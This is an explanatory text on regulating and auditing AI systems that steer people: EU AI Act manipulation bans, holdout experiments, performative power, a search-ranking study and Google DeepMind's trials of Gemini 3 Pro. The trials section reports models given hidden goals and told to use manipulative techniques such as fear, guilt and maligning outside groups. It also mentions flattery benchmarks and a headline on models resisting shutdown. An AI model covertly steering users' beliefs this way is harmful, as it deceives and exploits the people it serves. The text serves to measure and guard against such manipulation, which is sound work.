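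The driver behind a traffic-smoothing car has the least legal protection. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in cars and certain other regulated products, and the bans on manipulation are not among them. Software that controls a car's speed would probably count as high-risk, because its failure could injure people. Even if the bans applied, the car would probably not violate them, because it uses no obvious manipulative technique and delays drivers by only seconds. Vehicle and traffic laws cover the car's safety, but they generally do not require its maker to tell the drivers behind that it is shaping their behaviour.

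In the EU, a feed on one of the largest platforms faces the most rules, although the platform still has wide freedom to decide how to rank posts. The rules for a persuasive assistant depend on its purpose. Consumer law applies if the assistant is selling something. When a political campaign pays for the assistant, the EU's Political Advertising Regulation may require the campaign to disclose who is behind it and to get explicit consent before using personal data for targeting.

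The largest gap in the law concerns assistants that shift people's political or moral views by selecting which true facts to present, when nobody has paid for an advertisement and no individual suffers significant harm. The Code of Practice may require the model's developer to assess that risk, but users have no clear right to a neutral answer.

### The argument over significant harm

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes, legislators broadened the ban before adopting it, adding manipulative and deceptive techniques and removing the need for intent. They also raised the threshold from physical or psychological harm to significant harm, but added financial losses to the harms covered.

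A high threshold is easiest to defend as a way to limit when a severe penalty applies. Advertising, coaching and ordinary customer service involve some emotional influence, and few companies could be sure of complying with a ban on even mild manipulation. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's introductory text, makes clear that lawful advertising and medical treatment are not harmful manipulation in themselves. Authorities can use consumer and platform law against smaller harms.

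Critics can reply that AI systems make small harms profitable because they reach so many people. For example, a chatbot that tricks five million people out of €2 each takes €10 million without seriously hurting anyone. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but says the effect on individuals must also be significant in every case. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, however, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury.

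Psychological harm is also hard to prove. Harm that accumulates over time counts under the AI Act, but showing that an app gradually made someone dependent may take months of records that only the operator has. That person may also have had other problems that contributed to the harm. A threshold that seems reasonable may therefore protect few people in practice.

These objections are strongest where no other law applies. Consumer law can deal with the chatbot that takes €2, so the AI Act doesn't need to. A rule is much harder to find for an assistant that nudges millions of people toward its operator's politics. Lowering the threshold for everyone would put a lot of ordinary persuasion at risk of a 7% fine. A narrower remedy would require operators to disclose when they have instructed an assistant to favour one side, with smaller penalties for hiding it.

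## How to audit a system that steers people

A duty to disclose hidden instructions protects people only if somebody can check whether operators comply. Even an honest operator may not know how its system affects people, since a feed can change how they feel about the opposing political party without changing the number of likes and reposts.

An audit of a steering system should answer five questions:

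- How much does behaviour change, compared with a stated baseline?
- What means does the system use?
- Who changes, and does a small group react differently from everyone else?
- How long does the change last once the system stops?
- Did anything change that the operator was not trying to change?

An experiment can answer most of these questions if it runs long enough and measures enough things. To learn how a system steers people, an auditor also has to read its instructions and a sample of its output.

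### A randomised holdout

The most reliable way to measure a system's effect is to pick some people at random and give them a baseline instead of the system. The baseline might be newest-first order for a feed, or an ordinary donation page for a fundraising assistant. Because only chance decides who is in each group, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the system.

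Steering effects are often small, and small effects take many people to detect. If a share $p_1$ of the holdout group does something, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a change to $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is about:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For a change from 50% to 52%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 10,000 people per group. Detecting a 1-point change takes about 39,000 per group, and a 10-point change takes fewer than 400.

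A large platform can use a smaller holdout because it can compare the holdout with millions of other users. About 4,900 people, or 0.05% of a platform with ten million users, are then enough to detect the 2-point change.

Averages can hide harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of a harmful choice from 50% to 70%, but only among the most gullible 2% of users. The overall rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, and detecting that takes about 245,000 people per group. An auditor who studies only gullible users needs about 90 per group. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that singled out 2% of its users in much this way. Auditors should therefore decide in advance which kinds of vulnerable users to study separately.

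A holdout can also fail because people influence each other. Someone with a newest-first feed still reads posts that friends wrote to please the algorithm, so comparing this group with people who have the algorithmic feed may understate the algorithm's effect. The operator can assign whole communities to each feed instead of individuals, but people in one community tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With 100 people per community and a correlation of 0.02 between members, the study needs about three times as many people as it would if it assigned individuals.

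Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm has a lasting effect on whom people follow, so an operator should assign new users to groups with or without the system on the day they join, before it has influenced them. To find out how long an effect lasts, the operator should later switch the system off for some users and keep measuring.

If a system has no neutral version, the operator can randomise what the system favours. Herdağdelen and colleagues did this by flipping coins to set an agent's opinions.

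### How much a platform could change people

A holdout measures what a system does now. A regulator may also want to know what the operator could do by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $F$ is the set of changes the operator could make. $z_i$ is what person $i$ does now, $z_i^{f}$ is what that person would do after change $f$, and $d$ is the size of the difference between the two. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in what each person does. The formula averages the difference over everyone, then takes the largest average that any change in $F$ could produce ("sup").

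Suppose a video platform has four viewers and could change its recommendations in two ways. The table gives made-up figures for how many minutes of political video each viewer watches per day.

| Viewer | Now | If the platform promotes politics | If it reshuffles who sees politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Cai | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Dee | 40 | 44 | 30 |
| Average change per person | – | 3.5 | 10 |

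The platform's performative power is 10 minutes a day, but average viewing is 25 minutes under both versions, so an auditor who compared group averages would find no effect. Nobody can observe the same user under both versions at once, so an experiment usually gives only a lower bound on performative power.

The answer also depends on which people, changes and behaviours the auditor includes. Hardt and colleagues recommend using the measure to flag situations for further investigation, and they stress that power is not the same as harm.

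Power affects an operator's incentives. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning what people already like from steering them toward behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. The 2022 paper proves that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering. In the paper's simplified market, a monopoly that can personalise has the most power, while competition between two equally good services can reduce each one's power to zero.

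### Estimates from existing records

An auditor can sometimes estimate performative power without an experiment, by looking for cases where a tiny difference in score changes how a platform displays content. Two advertisements that score 7.01 and 7.00 are almost equally relevant, but one gets the top slot and the other the second. Across many such near-ties, the difference in clicks comes mostly from the position.

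Hardt and colleagues apply this idea to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a baseline of about 0.023, a 21% increase. The search engine could swap the top two advertisements for everyone, so its performative power is at least 0.0048 clicks per showing. This step assumes that the advertisements one person sees do not affect what others click, which is reasonable for advertisements but doubtful for posts that people discuss with their friends.

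Ordinary viewing records are harder to use. A feed shows cooking videos to people who already watch cooking videos, so an auditor who simply compared people who were shown these videos with people who weren't would mistake their tastes for the feed's influence. The auditor needs to compare people with the same history who saw different recommendations. This is possible only if the software sometimes makes different recommendations after the same history, a condition statisticians call overlap.

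*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a partial solution to this problem. Outside events, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin, change what people watch for reasons unrelated to the feed. If the feed responds to those changes, its recommendations vary too. The paper proves that unexpected changes of this kind in two successive periods provide enough variation to measure the feed's effect. A change in only one period is generally not enough, because the auditor still never sees the same recent viewing followed by different recommendations.

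The proof assumes that viewing and recommendations depend directly on only the previous period, which keeps the number of different histories small. The researchers illustrated why that matters with American avocado sales, treating price as the action and purchases as the response. When they considered one earlier period, every sales history occurred with both high and low prices. When they considered nine, histories covering about a quarter of the data never occurred with a high price, so the effect of a high price after them was unknown.

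People's habits often last longer than one period, and the same news story can affect viewing for weeks. An auditor should therefore trust such estimates less than a well-run experiment, even a fairly small one.

### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case raised the question of how many clicks a search engine can redirect by moving a result. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this without access to Google's algorithm.

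The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension between September 2023 and January 2024. Each time someone searched on Google or Bing, the extension picked an arrangement at random before showing the page. On Google it could leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide shopping boxes with or without the advertisements, or combine hiding with a swap. This took about 40 milliseconds, and people in a trial run did not seem to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited. After discarding everyone's first four days and some unreliable records, they had 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

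The first result normally drew 43% of clicks. In second place, the same result drew 24%, a loss of 44%, and in third place it drew about 16%. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, adding advertisements and boxes and moving the first result down one place together reduced its clicks by 66%. This estimate is less certain because only about 3% of the clicks came from such searches.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how this could affect a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is one of the top two results. If a change in the display removes about 53% of those clicks, the site loses 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic.

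The top result drew the most clicks no matter how the results were arranged, so an auditor who checked only whether people click on the top result would have approved every arrangement. Google's original order did seem to reflect relevance, because its first result drew more clicks at the top than the other results did when placed there.

The volunteers were people the researchers contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The method also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone uses the next one, so the changes have to be mild. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse.

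### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

An auditor can count clicks from a browser, but to find out whether an assistant changes beliefs, someone has to ask people. Akbulut and colleagues did this for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one each on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They randomly divided the 10,101 participants into three roughly equal groups:

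- The control group read cards that favoured one side and did not use AI.
- The "non-explicit steering" group talked to a model with a hidden goal. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- The "explicit steering" group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

Participants first gave an answer from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy, how they would split an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements they preferred. After reading the cards or exchanging at least five messages with the model, they answered again. The researchers counted how many people changed sides and how many moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale they already favoured.

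Participants then made two decisions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. In health, they could ask for an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told everyone so afterwards.

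These percentages come from the published counts:

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
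| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where it changed both beliefs and what people did with their bonus. In the policy studies it changed beliefs and petition signing, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the explicitly steered model got more people to change sides than the cards did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

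Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. In finance, the odds of strengthening a view were 4.76 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards, but a little under three times as many people did so.

The model may still be harmful on health. The health cards were already unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, so the model had less room to add to their effect. Participants also rated the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

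The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but those comparisons combined people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. Indian participants therefore behaved differently overall, which may have nothing to do with the model. To show that the model's influence varies by country, the researchers would have to measure the gap between the two groups in each country and compare those gaps. Their advice to test a system where people will use it is still sensible.

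### What transcripts can miss

The researchers also used another language model to count eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false urgency and blaming an outside group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the explicitly steered model's replies and 8.8% of the other version's. Yet the explicitly steered model did not do significantly better on any of the four policy outcomes.

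Some techniques may put people off. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with smaller changes in belief, while maligning an outside group and casting doubt on institutions or other people correlated with larger ones. The techniques may not have caused these differences, since the model may have used guilt because a person was already resisting. Both versions also made one-sided arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. That would fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that persuasion depends heavily on the number of factual claims.

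The model explicitly steered with manipulative instructions did significantly better than the other version on one finance outcome and two health outcomes. Nobody counted the manipulative techniques in those conversations, so it is unclear whether they made the difference.

An auditor who reads only transcripts can find out how a system treats people but not how much it changes their behavior. A model whose transcripts look polite and honest may influence almost as many people as one that uses guilt. An auditor who measures only outcomes would miss a companion app's attempts to shame users if most users ignored them.

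Automated transcript checks also need to be validated. The judging model's verdicts matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples, but they matched those of human reviewers only 57% of the time on a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version had flagged. They also matched experts' verdicts poorly on a small sample of hard cases. Auditors who report a single rate of manipulation should also report how often people disagreed about the difficult cases.

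### Simulated users and human trials

Human trials are slow, and researchers cannot ethically expose people to serious harm. Benchmarks avoid both problems. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses single prompts to test models for manipulative patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking. In other tests, one model plays the user through a whole conversation.

Developers can repeat persuasion tests whenever a model changes. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, and found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. This kind of test measures how readily a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, because no human takes part.

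Simulated users can also distort measurements of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with a language model, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of the explicitly steered model's replies and 22.3% of the other version's, both more than twice the rates with real people. The simulation ranked the two versions correctly but exaggerated how often people would encounter manipulation. The researchers think the rates were higher because simulated participants behaved differently in conversation.

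A sensible audit first uses simulations to search widely for problems, including with simulated users who seem lonely or suicidal. It then uses human trials to measure the effects that can be tested ethically. If a simulation shows that an assistant encourages self-harm, the developer should fix the assistant without waiting for a trial.

### What companies do with the results

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, and the security and deployment measures that go with them. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

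Google DeepMind used the trial method to test Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk areas, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation level as exploratory.

The definition gives no number for a "substantial" change. In the finance trial, the share of people who changed sides rose from 35% to 62% even when the model had no instruction to manipulate, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether that is substantial. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that the April 2026 version improves the framework but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The company could partly address this by publishing, before each trial, the result that would trigger extra safeguards.

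The framework also covers what a model could do if misused. A charity or shop that builds an assistant on the model still has to audit its own instructions, users and goal.

### Access for outsiders and records to keep

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU, that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, and that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. Qualified researchers can also get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. Regulators can demand data themselves and require a platform to explain how its recommender works.

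Article 40 gives researchers valuable access, but it does not require a platform to run a new experiment. Researchers who get only viewing records face the overlap problem, so they should ask for the results of tests the platform has already run. Large platforms constantly try out changes on random groups of users. Article 40 does not cover smoothing cars or assistants outside the largest platforms and search engines.

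An operator can make later audits much easier by keeping:

- the system's goal, reward function and instructions, with the date of every change;
- what it showed or said to each person, and the main alternatives it rejected;
- the probability of each choice, where the system chose partly at random;
- who was in a holdout, and what each group did afterwards;
- complaints, opt-outs and corrections.

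The probability that the system would send each message is easy to overlook. Suppose an exercise coach sends a gentle message to 10% of inactive users and 50% of active ones. An auditor who simply compared users who got the message with users who didn't would attribute the active users' extra walking to the message. If the operator has recorded the two percentages, the auditor can correct this by giving each inactive user who got the message five times the weight of each active user who got it. If not, the auditor has to guess the percentages.

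Detailed records also create risks for the people in them, a point Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) make about audit logs in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*. A companion app's transcripts may contain confessions users have made to nobody else. The operator can replace names with codes, let auditors read only a sample on a secure computer, and delete transcripts after a fixed period. The search experiment shows that a good audit sometimes needs very little personal data.

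### Audits for the car, the feed and the fundraiser

To audit cars that smooth traffic, the auditor should randomly choose which mornings they do it, because drivers on the same road affect each other. Suppose fuel use per mile normally varies by about 10% from one morning to the next. Detecting a 12% saving would take roughly 11 mornings with smoothing and 11 without, while a 5% saving would take about 63 of each. With five of each, the auditor could reliably detect only a saving of about 18% or more. The cars' controller should stay the same throughout.

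Roadside cameras like those of I-24 MOTION could follow every vehicle, including those behind the smoothing cars and in the next lane. The auditor should report travel time, hard braking and lane changes as well as fuel use. The auditor should also show how many drivers lost more than a minute, since some drivers can face long delays even when the average delay is small. The highway authority should publish the dates and collect complaints.

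A platform should assign new users at random to its normal feed, a newest-first feed, or one that ranks posts without predicting replies. The auditor would follow them for at least a year, including those who stop using the platform, and survey them on their feelings toward political opponents, their knowledge of the news and their satisfaction. If answers on a 100-point warmth scale have a standard deviation of 25, about 2,450 people per group must complete the survey to detect a 2-point difference. The auditor should also check which accounts people follow, then give everyone the same feed for a month to see which differences remain. Outside researchers could use a browser extension to check that the platform showed people what it claimed to.

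A charity that uses an AI assistant to persuade people to donate should randomly send potential donors to that assistant, a neutral one that only answers questions, or an ordinary donation page. Comparing total donations across the three groups would show whether the persuasive assistant increases giving. The auditor should also check a sample of its factual claims, count the manipulative techniques it uses, and look separately at donors who mention debt or distress. A month later, the charity should ask donors whether they regret the gift and whether they gave less to other charities because of it. If the assistant messages people unprompted, the auditor should include everyone it contacted, because those who ignored it or asked it to stop were targets too.
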